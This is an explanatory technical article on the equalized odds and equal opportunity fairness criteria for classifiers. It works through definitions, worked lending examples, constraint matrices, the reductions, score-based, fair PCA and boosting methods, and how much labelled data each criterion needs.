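# Equalized odds and equal opportunity: fairness constraints that condition on the true label

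## What equalized odds and equal opportunity require

Equalized odds and equal opportunity are fairness criteria for classifiers, the rules (usually learned from past cases) that sort people into classes such as "will repay the loan" and "will default". Each criterion compares a classifier's predictions across groups that differ in a protected attribute, such as race or sex, but only among people with the same true label, meaning the outcome that the classifier tries to predict. Equal opportunity requires that, among applicants who would repay, the share predicted to repay be the same in every group. Equalized odds also requires this share to be the same in every group among applicants who would default. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) introduced both criteria under these names in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, and both are still in common use. For instance, *Training Fair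 Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) treats them as two of three standard fairness notions for binary classification, alongside demographic parity, which ignores the true label.

### The setting and the error rates

In these definitions, X stands for the features that the classifier can use, such as income or payment history, and A stands for the protected attribute. Y is the true label, which is 1 for the favourable outcome and 0 otherwise, and Ŷ (read "Y-hat") is the prediction, also 0 or 1. Many systems compute a score and predict Ŷ = 1 for everyone whose score is above some threshold.

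A binary prediction and a binary outcome can combine in four ways. Garg, Villasenor and Foggo (2020), in *Fairness Metrics*, imagine a lender with 60 applicants from an orange group, of whom 40 would repay and 20 would default. Of the 40 who would repay, the model predicts repayment for 28 (true positives) and default for 12 (false negatives). Of the 20 who would default, it predicts repayment for 8 (false positives) and default for 12 (true negatives). The true positive rate is the share of people with Y = 1 whom the classifier predicts positive, here 28/40 = 0.7. The false positive rate is the share of people with Y = 0 whom it predicts positive, here 8/20 = 0.4. In the blue group, 20 applicants would repay and 20 would default. The model predicts repayment for 8 of the repayers and 4 of the defaulters, so the true positive rate is 0.4 and the false positive rate is 0.2.

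The false negative rate, which is the error rate among people with Y = 1, equals 1 minus the true positive rate, so groups have equal false negative rates exactly when they have equal true positive rates.

The word "positive" causes confusion in this literature. Work on loan default or reoffending often labels the bad outcome 1, so a false positive harms the person instead of helping them. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan point this out in their textbook chapter *Classification*.

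### The definitions

Demographic parity, also called statistical parity or independence, requires the same share of positive predictions in every group. For any two groups a and b:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b)

Demographic parity does not depend on the true label. The lender above violates it by predicting repayment for 60% of orange applicants (36 of 60) and 30% of blue applicants (12 of 40).

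Equalized odds requires the prediction to be independent of the protected attribute given the true label, in symbols Ŷ ⊥ A | Y. For binary predictions and labels that comes to two equations:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a, Y = 1) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b, Y = 1)

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a, Y = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b, Y = 0)

The top line equates true positive rates, and the bottom line equates false positive rates. According to the survey *What-is and How-to for Fairness in Machine Learning* (2022), once the true value of the target is known, knowing the person's group should not change the prediction. A classifier that satisfies equalized odds may still select more people from one group than from another, as long as the difference comes entirely from how many people in each group have Y = 1.

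Equal opportunity requires only the top equation. In lending, people who would pay back a loan must have the same chance of getting it whatever their group, and the criterion places no requirement on how people who would default are treated. Equalized odds therefore implies equal opportunity, but not the reverse. Some authors use the bottom equation alone and call it "predictive equality". The decisions for orange and blue applicants violate all three criteria, since the true positive rates are 0.7 and 0.4 and the false positive rates are 0.4 and 0.2.

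Exact equality is rare in real data, so evaluations usually report the gap between the groups' rates, where zero means perfect parity. The conditional-independence form of equalized odds also applies to scores and to labels with more than two values. If a score satisfies it, so does every classifier made by applying one threshold to that score. But according to *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (2026), equal opportunity has no direct extension to problems with more than two classes, and authors use inconsistent names for the substitutes.

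All three criteria depend only on the joint distribution of Y, A and Ŷ. Hardt and colleagues call such criteria "oblivious". An auditor can check them without seeing the features or the model, which helps when, for example, a credit score is proprietary. But different mechanisms can produce the same joint distribution, and no oblivious test can distinguish between them. So Hardt and colleagues did not want anyone to treat a pass as proof of fairness or a failure as proof of unfairness. They offered the criteria as a way to find and measure problems that need closer investigation.

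### Where the criteria came from

Researchers in educational testing had worked with similar statistical criteria in the 1960s and 1970s. In machine learning, two teams arrived at the same idea in 2016: Hardt, Price and Srebro, and Zafar, Valera and colleagues. In *Fairness Beyond Disparate Treatment & Disparate Impact*, Zafar and colleagues defined disparate mistreatment as a difference in a system's misclassification rates between groups. They described the work of Hardt and colleagues as concurrent and its criterion as equivalent to theirs. Gajane and Pechenizkiy (2017), in *On Formalizing Fairness in Prediction with Machine Learning*, also treat the two proposals as independent. Hardt and colleagues adjusted the outputs of a finished model, with thresholds that could vary by group, whereas Zafar and colleagues built the condition into training.

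Zafar and colleagues' notion of fairness matches equalized odds only when it uses the false positive rate and the false negative rate together. They allowed five ways of measuring misclassification, including the overall error rate and the share of errors among people predicted positive, and left the choice to the application. In pretrial detention, one might care most about false positives, since those put innocent people in jail. In lending, the false negative rate measures the share of deserving applicants whom the lender turns away.

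Their illustration also shows that equal error rates do not guarantee the same decision for a man and a woman with the same features. Police must decide whether to stop six pedestrians, three men and three women, on suspicion of carrying a weapon. Two of the men and two of the women are armed. One of the fictitious classifiers stops one armed man, the unarmed man, one armed woman and the unarmed woman. Its error rates are the same for both sexes, so there is no disparate mistreatment. Yet it stops a woman who has a suspicious bulge in her clothing and is not near a crime scene, and does not stop a man with the same two features.

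### An example with 200 people

Suppose that groups A and B have 100 people each (the letters here name groups, not the attribute). In group A, 60 people have Y = 1, so the base rate is 0.6. In group B, 30 do, so the base rate is 0.3. A classifier has a true positive rate of 0.8 and a false positive rate of 0.1 in both groups. In group A it selects 0.8 × 60 = 48 people correctly and 0.1 × 40 = 4 wrongly. In group B it selects 0.8 × 30 = 24 correctly and 0.1 × 70 = 7 wrongly. The last column shows group B after its false positive rate rises to 0.2.

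| | Group A | Group B | Group B, false positive rate 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with Y = 1 | 60 | 30 | 30 |
| People with Y = 0 | 40 | 70 | 70 |
| True positives | 48 | 24 | 24 |
| False positives | 4 | 7 | 14 |
| Selected | 52 | 31 | 38 |
| Correct predictions | 84 | 87 | 80 |

The original rates satisfy both equalized odds and equal opportunity, but not demographic parity, because the classifier selects 52% of one group and 31% of the other. A classifier selects a share TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p) of a group with base rate p, where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. If both rates are equal across the groups, the selection shares differ by (TPR − FPR) times the difference in base rates, here 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. This gap is zero only if the base rates are equal or if TPR = FPR, which would mean that the prediction carries no information about Y.

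*Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak, 2026) gives a mortgage example of the uninformative case. A bank screens 6,000 experienced workers, a third of whom repay on time, and 2,000 young workers, a tenth of whom do. At one setting, it passes 30% of the repayers and 30% of the defaulters in each group. Demographic parity and equalized odds both hold, but the screening is no better than random selection at distinguishing repayers from defaulters.

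Accuracy differs too, at 84% in group A and 87% in group B. The classifier is right about 90% of the people with Y = 0 but only 80% of those with Y = 1, so accuracy is higher in the group with more Y = 0 people. Equalized odds makes accuracy equal within each label but not necessarily overall, and the statement by Hardt and colleagues that it "enforces that the accuracy is equally high in all demographics" is true only in that sense. With error rates of 16% and 13%, this classifier would be unfair under the version of disparate mistreatment that uses overall error.

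When the false positive rate in group B rises to 0.2, people there who would default become twice as likely to get a loan as their counterparts in group A, which violates equalized odds. Equal opportunity still holds because the change does not affect the 30 people with Y = 1.

If base rates changed instead, so that group B had 50 people with Y = 1, and the classifier kept its original true and false positive rates, it would select 40 + 5 = 45 people from that group. The gap in selection would shrink from 21 points to 7, but equalized odds would still hold. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) states that equalized odds depends only on how predictions are distributed given label and group, so a change in base rates alone does not affect it.

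### The two objections to demographic parity

Hardt and colleagues gave two reasons for conditioning on Y. Both are faults in demographic parity that they credited *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) with identifying.

Demographic parity can rule out a perfect predictor. Suppose 60 of 100 people in group A and 30 of 100 in group B would repay a loan. A classifier that made no mistakes would select exactly those people, which violates demographic parity because the selection rates differ. Selecting 45 from each group would satisfy it, but the classifier would have to refuse at least 15 people in group A who would repay and accept at least 15 in group B who would default. Selecting any other equal number between 30 and 60 also produces at least 30 errors, and numbers outside that range produce more, so no classifier that satisfies demographic parity in this example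 can be more than 85% accurate. Equalized odds doesn't limit accuracy in this way, since a perfect predictor has a true positive rate of 1 and a false positive rate of 0 in every group.

The practical importance of this is less clear than the arithmetic. Gajane and Pechenizkiy cite a review by Holzer and Neumark, which found the efficiency case against affirmative action "weak at best", and a study in India that found no loss of efficiency. But those findings are about whole institutions, while the objection is about a classifier scored against Y. The findings and the objection could both be right if Y captures only part of what an employer or a college gains from the people it selects.

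The other fault is that demographic parity allows careless selection in one group. A firm could use the classifier to hire 52 people from group A, 48 of them qualified, and then pick 52 people from group B at random. On average, about 16 of the group B hires would be qualified and 36 would not, yet demographic parity would hold exactly. The firm's selection would then give group B a poor track record. *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) calls this a self-fulfilling prophecy and describes a decision maker who does it on purpose. It can also happen unintentionally, since a firm with little training data on group B may be worse at telling who in that group is qualified.

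Equalized odds and equal opportunity both rule out the random draw, because a qualified member of group B would have a 52% chance of selection, compared with 80% in group A. But equal opportunity alone is a weaker safeguard than this example suggests. If the firm selects 24 of the 30 qualified people in group B, as the classifier did, and then adds 28 unqualified ones, it satisfies demographic parity, with 52 hires from each group, and equal opportunity, with a true positive rate of 0.8 in both. Yet more than half of the recruits from group B are unqualified. Equalized odds rules out this outcome because it also requires equal false positive rates, which here are 0.4 in group B and 0.1 in group A.

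Dwork and colleagues had instead proposed treating similar people similarly, according to a publicly agreed measure of how similar any two people are for the task at hand. Such a measure is hard to obtain. The 2016 criteria replace it with the true label, so that people count as comparable if they have the same Y. *Classification* describes the label as a way to divide the population into "strata of equal claim to acceptance".

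Treating everyone with the same true label as equally deserving is a moral assumption as well as a technical convenience. Heidari, Gummadi and colleagues (2018) made it explicit in *A Moral Framework for Understanding of Fair ML through Economic Models* by mapping fairness criteria onto a formal version of John Rawls's principle of equal opportunity, which says that people of equal merit should have equal prospects whatever their background. Under this assumption, the full Rawlsian condition corresponds to equalized odds, not to the weaker criterion called equal opportunity. If everyone is equally deserving whatever their label, demographic parity follows instead. The assumption behind equalized odds is hard to defend where past injustice has shaped the recorded labels. Gajane and Pechenizkiy still see a use for demographic parity in such cases, since an auditor can compute it without any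 labels.

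## How a constraint picks its training examples by their label

Equal opportunity and equalized odds use the label to determine which training examples enter each constraint. Demographic parity needs no labels because everyone in a group counts towards the group's selection rate.

### Twelve training examples

Suppose that group A has four training examples with Y = 1 and two with Y = 0, while group B has two with Y = 1 and four with Y = 0. Call an example with Y = 1 a positive and one with Y = 0 a negative, whatever the classifier predicts for it. The classifier's 12 predictions, each 0 or 1, form a column vector ŷ, and each criterion becomes a row of 12 numbers. Multiplying the row by ŷ gives the gap between the groups, and the criterion holds when the product is zero. All examples in a cell, meaning those that share a group and a label, have the same entry:

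| Row | Group A, Y = 1 (4 examples) | Group A, Y = 0 (2 examples) | Group B, Y = 1 (2 examples) | Group B, Y = 0 (4 examples) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | 1/6 | 1/6 | −1/6 | −1/6 |
| Equal opportunity | 1/4 | 0 | −1/2 | 0 |
| Equal false positive rates | 0 | 1/2 | 0 | −1/4 |

The entries in the demographic parity row are 1/6 and −1/6 because each selection rate is an average over six people. In the equal opportunity row, group A's true positive rate is an average over four people and group B's is an average over two, and the entries for the six negatives are zero. Deleting the zero columns reduces this 1×12 matrix to a 1×6 matrix without changing the gap.

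Equalized odds adds a row for false positive rates to the equal opportunity row, so its matrix is 2×12. Every column has exactly one nonzero entry. All 12 examples therefore affect the constraint, but no average includes both positives and negatives.

Suppose a classifier predicts 1 for three of group A's four positives and one of its two negatives, and for one of group B's two positives and one of its four negatives. The selection rates are 4/6 and 2/6, so the demographic parity gap is 1/3. The true positive rates are 3/4 and 1/2, and the false positive rates are 1/2 and 1/4, so both gaps are 1/4. If the classifier instead predicts 0 for group A's false positive, the demographic parity gap falls to 1/6 and the gap in false positive rates goes from 1/4 to −1/4. The equal opportunity gap, which is the gap in true positive rates, is still 1/4.

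A constraint can also use labels without excluding any examples. The row for equal accuracy, which Zafar and colleagues allowed as one version of disparate mistreatment, has entries of 1/6 for group A's positives and group B's negatives and −1/6 for everyone else. The product must equal 1/3 instead of zero because group B has more negatives and each correct rejection adds to accuracy. The original classifier meets this condition, with four correct predictions out of six in each group, but violates the other three criteria.

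Exact equality is hard to reach with so few people. Group B has only two positives, so the true positive rates can match only at 0, 1/2 or 1. Of the 4,096 possible prediction vectors, 924 satisfy demographic parity, 896 satisfy equal opportunity and 196 satisfy equalized odds. This is one reason practical methods allow a small gap.

The constraint can affect a person's prediction even if their entry in the row is zero. If a negative and a positive have the same features, a classifier that uses only those features must treat them alike. *Balancing Fairness and Accuracy in Data-Restricted Binary Classification* (Lazri, Dervovic and colleagues, 2024) uses a population version of these rows. It divides the feature space into 256 regions and gives each region a score, the probability of a positive prediction there. For each region, the equal opportunity row contains the share of group A's positives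 who fall in it minus the share of group B's positives who do. Only positives determine these entries, but when the classifier cannot use the protected attribute, everyone in a region gets the same score, including the negatives.

### Fewer examples or fewer rows

Calling the constraint matrix for equal opportunity "reduced" is ambiguous, because it could mean fewer examples or fewer rows. The matrix has one row, which uses six examples. The demographic parity matrix also has one row, but that row uses 12 examples. The equalized odds matrix has two rows, one of which uses the same six examples as the equal opportunity row.

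When a row has fewer examples, its average is a noisier estimate of the true rate. Removing rows gives the classifier more freedom, in this case over its false positive rates.

Neither change removes anyone from the training set. The classification error is

err = (1/12) × (number of negatives predicted 1 + number of positives predicted 0)

and it has a term for every example. Suppose that someone took the 1×6 matrix as a reason to train on the positives alone. A classifier that predicted 1 for everyone would then make no errors on the training data and would satisfy equal opportunity exactly, but it would be useless for screening.

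### The general form

Rows that act on individual predictions are convenient for 12 people. For larger problems, Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018), in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, write the constraints in terms of averages:

Mμ(h) ≤ c

Here h is the classifier, μ(h) is a list of averages, M is the constraint matrix, and c is a list of the violations that the user will tolerate, all zero if the criterion must hold exactly. Each average has the form

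μ_j(h) = E[g_j(X, A, Y, h(X)) | E_j]

where g_j is the quantity to average and E_j is the conditioning event, which determines who belongs to the average. The quantity g_j can depend on the classifier, but the event cannot. For demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalized odds, g_j is simply the prediction h(X), and the criteria differ only in their events.

With two groups, demographic parity has three events: being in group A, being in group B, and a third that includes everyone. Equal opportunity adds the condition Y = 1 to each of them. Agarwal and colleagues compare each group with the overall average, not with the other group, and split each equation into two inequalities so that the user can allow some slack. That gives four constraints on three averages:

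| Constraint | Average for group A | Average for group B | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A is not above the overall average | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Group A is not below it | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Group B is not above it | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Group B is not below it | 0 | −1 | 1 |

Demographic parity and equal opportunity use this same 4×3 matrix, M. The label determines which training examples enter the averages that M multiplies. In the 12-column version, it determined which entries of the matrix were zero.

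The two versions require the same thing when c is zero. In the example, the true positive rate is 3/4 in group A, 1/2 in group B and 2/3 among all six positives. Group A is 1/12 above the overall rate and group B is 1/6 below it, or one third and two thirds of the 1/4 gap between the groups. These proportions hold for any predictions because group A has two thirds of the positives, so all four inequalities are multiples of the single equal opportunity row. If each group may differ from the overall rate by up to 0.1, group B reaches the limit first, and the two groups' rates can differ by up to 0.15.

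With two groups, equalized odds has eight constraints on six averages, three among positives and three among negatives. Its 8×6 matrix contains two copies of the 4×3 matrix, one for each label, and zeros everywhere else. In Fairlearn, a Python library that implements the method, the number of constraints for equalized odds is the number of groups times the number of labels times two. Equal opportunity, which Fairlearn calls true positive rate parity, has half as many constraints because the library defines an event only for Y = 1.

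The paper's formula for the equalized odds matrix gives the entry −1 for the overall average among people with label y′, without requiring y′ to match the row's label. Read literally, the formula makes each row subtract both the overall true positive rate and the overall false positive rate. A perfect classifier would then violate the constraints, since each group's false positive rate of 0 would have to equal 1 + 0. The −1 must apply only where the labels match, as it does in the inequalities that Agarwal and colleagues write out just before the formula.

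### From constraints to costs

The word "reductions" in the paper's title refers to turning a constrained problem into a series of ordinary training problems in which some mistakes count more than others. The learner receives two costs for each example i, C⁰ᵢ for predicting 0 and C¹ᵢ for predicting 1, and looks for the classifier with the lowest total cost.

To find these costs, Agarwal and colleagues add a penalty for each constraint to the classification error:

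L(h, λ) = err(h) + Σ_k λ_k [(Mμ(h))_k − c_k]

The multiplier λ_k ≥ 0 is the price of violating constraint k. Let n be the number of training examples and p_j the share of them that fall in event E_j. When g_j is the prediction, the average over the event is

μ_j(h) = (1 / (n p_j)) × (sum of h(Xᵢ) over the examples in E_j)

Substituting this into L, multiplying by n and collecting the terms for each example gives

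C⁰ᵢ = 1 if Yᵢ = 1, and 0 otherwise

C¹ᵢ = (1 if Yᵢ = 0, and 0 otherwise) + Σ M_kj λ_k / p_j

where the sum covers every constraint k and every event j that contains example i. Division by p_j means that a member of a small cell gets a larger adjustment than a member of a large one.

For equal opportunity, let λ_a be the multiplier for "group a is not above the overall average" minus the multiplier for "group a is not below it". For a positive in group a, the cost of predicting 1 becomes

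C¹ᵢ = λ_a / p_(a,1) − (sum of the λ's over all groups) / p_1

where p_(a,1) is the share of all examples that are positives in group a, and p_1 is the share that are positives in any group. A negative belongs to none of the events, so the sum is empty and C¹ᵢ = 1, exactly as it would be without the constraint. In its documentation for this criterion, Fairlearn describes the weights for Y = 0 as zero. That refers to the adjustment from the constraint, since the negatives keep their ordinary cost of misclassification.

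In the 12-example data, p_(A,1) = 1/3, p_(B,1) = 1/6 and p_1 = 1/2. The largest violation of equal opportunity is that group B's true positive rate is 1/6 too low. If the multiplier for this constraint is 0.1 and the rest are zero, then λ_B = −0.1. The penalty for predicting 1 is then 0.1 / (1/2) = 0.2 for each of group A's positives and −0.1 / (1/6) + 0.2 = −0.4, a reward, for each of group B's. The table compares this with the other criteria. The demographic parity column has a multiplier of 0.1 on group B's low selection rate, and the equalized odds column adds a multiplier of 0.1 on group A's high false positive rate.

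| Cost of predicting 1 | No constraint | Demographic parity | Equal opportunity | Equalized odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, Y = 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Group A, Y = 0 | 1 | 1.1 | 1 | 1.4 |
| Group B, Y = 1 | 0 | −0.1 | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| Group B, Y = 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.8 |

Demographic parity makes the same adjustment for everyone in a group, regardless of label. Equalized odds adjusts positives and negatives separately, and equal opportunity adjusts only the positives.

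The learner's choice depends only on the difference between an example's two costs, so these costs are equivalent to weights on the training examples. Under equal opportunity, each of group A's positives has a weight of 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, each of group B's 1 + 0.4 = 1.4, and each negative 1. The six positives still have a total weight of 4 × 0.8 + 2 × 1.4 = 6, so the constraint has moved weight from group A's positives to group B's.

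A larger multiplier can reverse a label. At a multiplier of 0.6, predicting 1 for one of group A's positives carries a penalty of 1.2, while predicting 0 still carries a penalty of 1. The learner therefore treats these four people as negatives, with a small weight of 0.2. This is why Fairlearn's reference pages describe the method as both reweighting and relabelling the data. Under equal opportunity, the method never relabels a negative.

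The full algorithm repeatedly trains a classifier with the current costs, then raises the multipliers of the violated constraints relative to the others. The final classifier picks one of the trained classifiers at random for each prediction. Training requires the protected attribute, but prediction doesn't unless the attribute is also one of the features.

Extra constraints add little computation. The paper's upper limit on the number of training rounds grows with the logarithm of one more than the number of constraints, so going from four constraints to eight raises it by about 37%. Extra constraints matter more in the paper's simpler alternative, which searches a grid of multipliers. With two groups, the grid has one dimension for demographic parity and two for equalized odds. With four groups, it has three and six, which Agarwal and colleagues found required too much computation.

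### Why calibration does not fit

Calibration within groups requires that, in every group, the share of people with Y = 1 among those with a given score equals that score. Agarwal and colleagues exclude calibration from their framework because it conditions on the score, which depends on the classifier. For the same reason, they exclude predictive parity, which requires the share of people with Y = 1 among those predicted positive to be the same in every group.

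In the 12-example data, the classifier predicts 1 for four people in group A, three of them positives, and for two people in group B, one of them a positive, so the shares are 3/4 and 1/2. If the classifier instead predicted 0 for group A's false positive, that group's share would rise to 3/3, because the average would cover three people instead of four. A fixed row of 12 numbers can't reproduce this, because its entries would have to change with the predictions. Fixing the common share in advance would make the condition linear again, but predictive parity allows the shares to take any value as long as they are equal.

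### Equal average scores

Even when the events are fixed, true positive rates are hard to optimise because a small change in a model's weights usually changes no predictions but occasionally flips one. Donini, Oneto and colleagues (2018), in *Empirical Risk Minimization Under Fairness Constraints*, avoid this problem by comparing average scores instead of the shares of people above a threshold. Their version of equal opportunity requires positives to have the same average score in every group.

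Their model computes the score f(x) = ⟨w, φ(x)⟩, the inner product of a weight vector w and a feature vector φ(x), and predicts the favourable outcome when the score is above zero. If u_A and u_B are the average feature vectors of the positives in groups A and B, the constraint is

|⟨w, u_A − u_B⟩| ≤ ε

This is the equal opportunity row from the 12-example matrix, applied to scores instead of predictions. The scores of the four positive examples in group A, each weighted by 1/4, and the two in group B, each weighted by −1/2, sum to ⟨w, u_A − u_B⟩. Training still minimises the loss over all n examples.

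If ε = 0, the weight vector must be orthogonal to u_A − u_B. For a linear model, a user can achieve this by dropping one feature and adjusting the others. Suppose a lender uses income and years in work, in suitable units, and the averages among positives are (5, 3) in group A and (3, 2) in group B. The difference is (2, 1). The method drops income, the feature with the largest difference, and replaces years in work with years − income/2. Among positives, the new feature averages 3 − 2.5 = 0.5 in group A and 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 in group B, so any linear model that uses it satisfies the constraint. The transformation applies to everyone, including the negatives, although only positives determined the ratio of 1/2. Losing one feature is severe when there are only two, but a model with 50 features would still have 49.

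The constraint looks different in kernel methods, which replace explicit features with a measure K of how similar two examples are. The weight vector is then a combination of all training examples, with one coefficient αᵢ for each, and the constraint becomes

|Σᵢ αᵢ (average of K_ij over positives j in group A − average of K_ij over positives j in group B)| ≤ ε

The outer sum includes negatives, and their entries are usually not zero, because a negative can be more similar to one group's positives than to the other's. The constraint again has 12 columns in the example, though its averages still come only from the six positives. The matrix for equal opportunity therefore has zeros for the negatives if its columns stand for predictions, but usually not if they stand for coefficients.

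Equal average scores do not guarantee equal true positive rates. If group A's positives have scores of 3, −1, −1 and −1 and group B's have scores of 1 and −1, both averages are zero, but the true positive rates are 1/4 and 1/2. Donini and colleagues prove that the gap in true positive rates is at most half the gap in average scores plus a correction. The correction is calculated by replacing each positive's score with +1 or −1 according to its sign, adding up the absolute changes in the two groups' averages, and halving the result. In this example the correction is 1/4, so the bound equals the actual gap. The approximation is good when most positives have scores near +1 or −1, or when the differences between the scores and their replacements cancel out within each group.

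Donini and colleagues found that the correction was small on their data. With ε = 0, their modified support vector machines had gaps in true positive rates of 0.01 to 0.10 on the test data of five datasets, compared with 0.09 to 0.45 for ordinary support vector machines. Some of the remaining gap would exist even with an exact training constraint, because the test data contain different people. Agarwal and colleagues are more critical of methods of this type. They write that the guarantees of such methods typically depend on strong assumptions about the data.

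Oneto and Chiappa (2020), in *Fairness in Machine Learning*, extend the approach to equalized odds. They compute the differences between groups' average feature vectors separately for each label and make them the columns of a matrix, called D here to avoid confusion with the protected attribute. The constraint is ‖Dᵀw‖₁ ≤ ε, or Dᵀw = 0 if ε is zero. When ε is zero and there are two groups and two labels, w must be orthogonal to u_A − u_B among positives and to the corresponding difference among negatives. As in the 2×12 matrix, no column of D mixes labels. The norm adds up the absolute gaps, so the two labels share a single allowance ε, whereas in the framework of Agarwal and colleagues each constraint has its own. The same construction works for numerical outcomes such as income if the user divides them into brackets, which serve as labels.

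### Fair PCA

Principal component analysis (PCA) compresses data by projecting d features onto a smaller number k of directions, chosen to lose as little of the data as possible. *Efficient fair PCA for fair representation learning* (Kleindessner, Russell and colleagues, 2023) adds a fairness constraint so that models trained on the compressed data have less information about group membership.

Their basic version aims at demographic parity. Let X be the d×n data matrix, with one column for each example, and let U be the d×k matrix of directions. Let z be a vector that contains 1 for members of one group and 0 for members of the other, minus its own average. The constraint is

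zᵀXᵀU = 0

Under this constraint, both groups have the same average after the projection, or equivalently, no linear function of the compressed data is correlated with group membership. In the 12-example data, z is 1/2 for group A and −1/2 for group B, which is three times the demographic parity row.

Because zᵀXᵀ is a single row of d numbers, the constraint rules out only one direction, and the solution takes three steps:

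1. Find d − 1 perpendicular directions of length one that are all orthogonal to zᵀXᵀ, and make them the columns of a matrix R. They span the null space of zᵀXᵀ.
2. Run ordinary PCA within that space by finding the k eigenvectors of RᵀXXᵀR with the largest eigenvalues. These are the columns of a matrix Λ.
3. Return U = RΛ.

The running time grows with n and d at the same rate as for ordinary PCA. For some datasets, no linear projection of the required size removes all information about group membership. Kleindessner and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, equal averages are enough to remove this information when each group follows a normal distribution and the two distributions differ only in their means. In other cases, a nonlinear classifier may still tell the groups apart.

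For equal opportunity, Kleindessner and colleagues apply the procedure only to examples with Y = 1. The vector z then has entries of 1/3 for group A's four positives and −2/3 for group B's two, so it equals the equal opportunity row multiplied by 4/3. Any linear model trained on the procedure's output gives the positives in both groups the same average score, so it satisfies the constraint of Donini and colleagues with ε = 0.

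But the restriction also affects the choice of directions, since XXᵀ is now computed only from positives. In the constrained models of Agarwal and colleagues and of Donini and colleagues, the fairness constraint excludes the negatives but the objective includes them. Here both exclude them, and the negatives are used only when someone trains a classifier on the compressed data. This could discard useful information. Suppose that no one who repays has ever missed a payment, while most defaulters have. The number of missed payments does not vary among positives, so after the usual centring of the data, keeping it does not improve the PCA fit, although it may be the best predictor of default. Computing the null space from the positives and the eigenvectors from everyone could avoid this, but the projection would fit the positives less closely.

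### Projected boosting

In *Projected Boosting with Fairness Constraints*, Asiaee and Aryan (2026) also select examples by label, but their constraint applies to the training examples' weights and does not involve predictions. They modify AdaBoost, an algorithm that combines many simple classifiers. In each round, AdaBoost gives more weight to the examples that the current combination gets wrong and trains the next simple classifier on the reweighted data. Their version, FairProj, replaces these weights with the closest set that satisfies the constraint before training the next classifier. It still uses AdaBoost's original weights to decide how much that classifier counts.

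For equal opportunity, the total weight of group A's positives may differ from the total weight of group B's positives by at most ε. With equal weights of 1/12, the totals in the 12-example data are 1/3 and 1/6. If ε = 0, FairProj lowers the weight of each positive in group A to about 0.061 and raises the weight of each positive in group B to about 0.121, so that both totals are about 0.243. The weight of each negative rises from 0.083 to 0.086 only because the weights must add up to 1. For equalized odds, FairProj adds a similar constraint on the negatives.

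The method of Agarwal and colleagues also shifts weight towards group B's positives, but it does so in response to a gap in true positive rates and stops when the gap closes. FairProj's constraint depends only on each cell's weight, so a classifier that rejected every positive in group B could satisfy it. If both groups had the same number of positives, the constraint would hold from the start, however unequal the predictions were. Asiaee and Aryan acknowledge this, calling the constraint a "reweighting surrogate" and leaving its effect on the classifier to experiments.

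The results are mixed. On the Adult dataset, which is used to predict income, the gap in true positive rates between men and women fell from 0.185 with AdaBoost to 0.043 with the looser constraint (ε = 0.25) and 0.029 with the tighter one (ε = 0.10). On the German credit dataset, it fell from 0.097 to 0.046 with the looser constraint and 0.063 with the tighter one, but the difference between the two settings is well within the variation between runs. On the COMPAS reoffending dataset, the looser constraint changed nothing because the weights already satisfied it, and the tighter one reduced the gap only from 0.188 to 0.169.

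Even the improvement on Adult may not be due to the balanced weights alone. AdaBoost ran for 100 rounds, but FairProj stopped after an average of 10 rounds with the looser setting and about five with the tighter one, when new classifiers no longer did better than chance on the original weights. Asiaee and Aryan do not report the gap for ordinary AdaBoost stopped equally early, so we cannot tell how much of the improvement comes from the constraint and how much from a simpler model. Their theorem on how fast the training error falls does not cover the Adult run they examine. It requires each new classifier's advantage over chance to exceed a term that measures how far the weights have moved, but in that run the advantage averaged 0.133 and the term averaged 0.326.

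## How many labelled examples each constraint needs

Equal opportunity and equalized odds compare averages over cells, so the smallest cell limits how precisely anyone can measure or enforce them, even if the rest of the data set is large.

### Fifty records out of 10,000

Suppose a lender has 10,000 records, 10% of them are in group B, and 5% of those have Y = 1. The lender then has 50 records for estimating group B's true positive rate. For a fixed classifier tested on m independent records, an observed rate r has a standard error of √(r(1 − r)/m). If r = 0.7 and m = 50, this is about 0.065, so a 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.57 to 0.83. The table compares the three rates in group B, assuming a false positive rate of 0.1.

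| Rate in group B | Records | Value | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | 50 | 0.70 | 0.065 |
| False positive rate | 950 | 0.10 | 0.010 |
| Selection rate | 1,000 | 0.13 | 0.011 |

Demographic parity uses the selection rate, which is estimated from all 1,000 records and is about six times as precise as the true positive rate. Equalized odds also uses the false positive rate, which is precise here too. In a group where almost everyone has Y = 1, the false positive rate would be noisy instead, and equalized odds would be much harder to check than equal opportunity.

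More records from group A would barely improve the estimate of the gap between the groups' true positive rates. Suppose 20% of group A's 9,000 members (1,800 people) have Y = 1, and its true positive rate is also 0.7. The estimated gap then has a standard error of 0.066. Ten times as many records from group A would reduce this only to 0.065, while 50 more positives from group B would reduce it to 0.047.

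### Checking a finished classifier

Exact equality is hard to reach on a small sample, as in the 12-example data. Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues note in *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors* (2017) that cells of two and three people can have equal rates only at 0 or 1. Larger cells can have the same problem. If two groups have 50 and 1,800 positives, their true positive rates can match at any multiple of 1/50, but with 50 and 1,801 they can match only at 0 or 1. Even if the rates matched exactly on the sample, they would almost certainly not match exactly in the population.

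Woodworth and colleagues therefore allow each gap to be as large as some tolerance α. The tolerance applies to rates within cells, not to shares of the whole population. A 1% limit on differences in population shares would allow the lender to reject all of group B's positives, because they make up only 0.5% of its applicants.

Their test flags a classifier if either gap exceeds α/2 on the sample. Let min P be the smallest cell's share of the population. With probability above 1 − δ, the test clears a classifier whose true gaps are zero, or flags one with a true gap of at least α, provided that

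n > 16 log(32/δ) / (α² min P)

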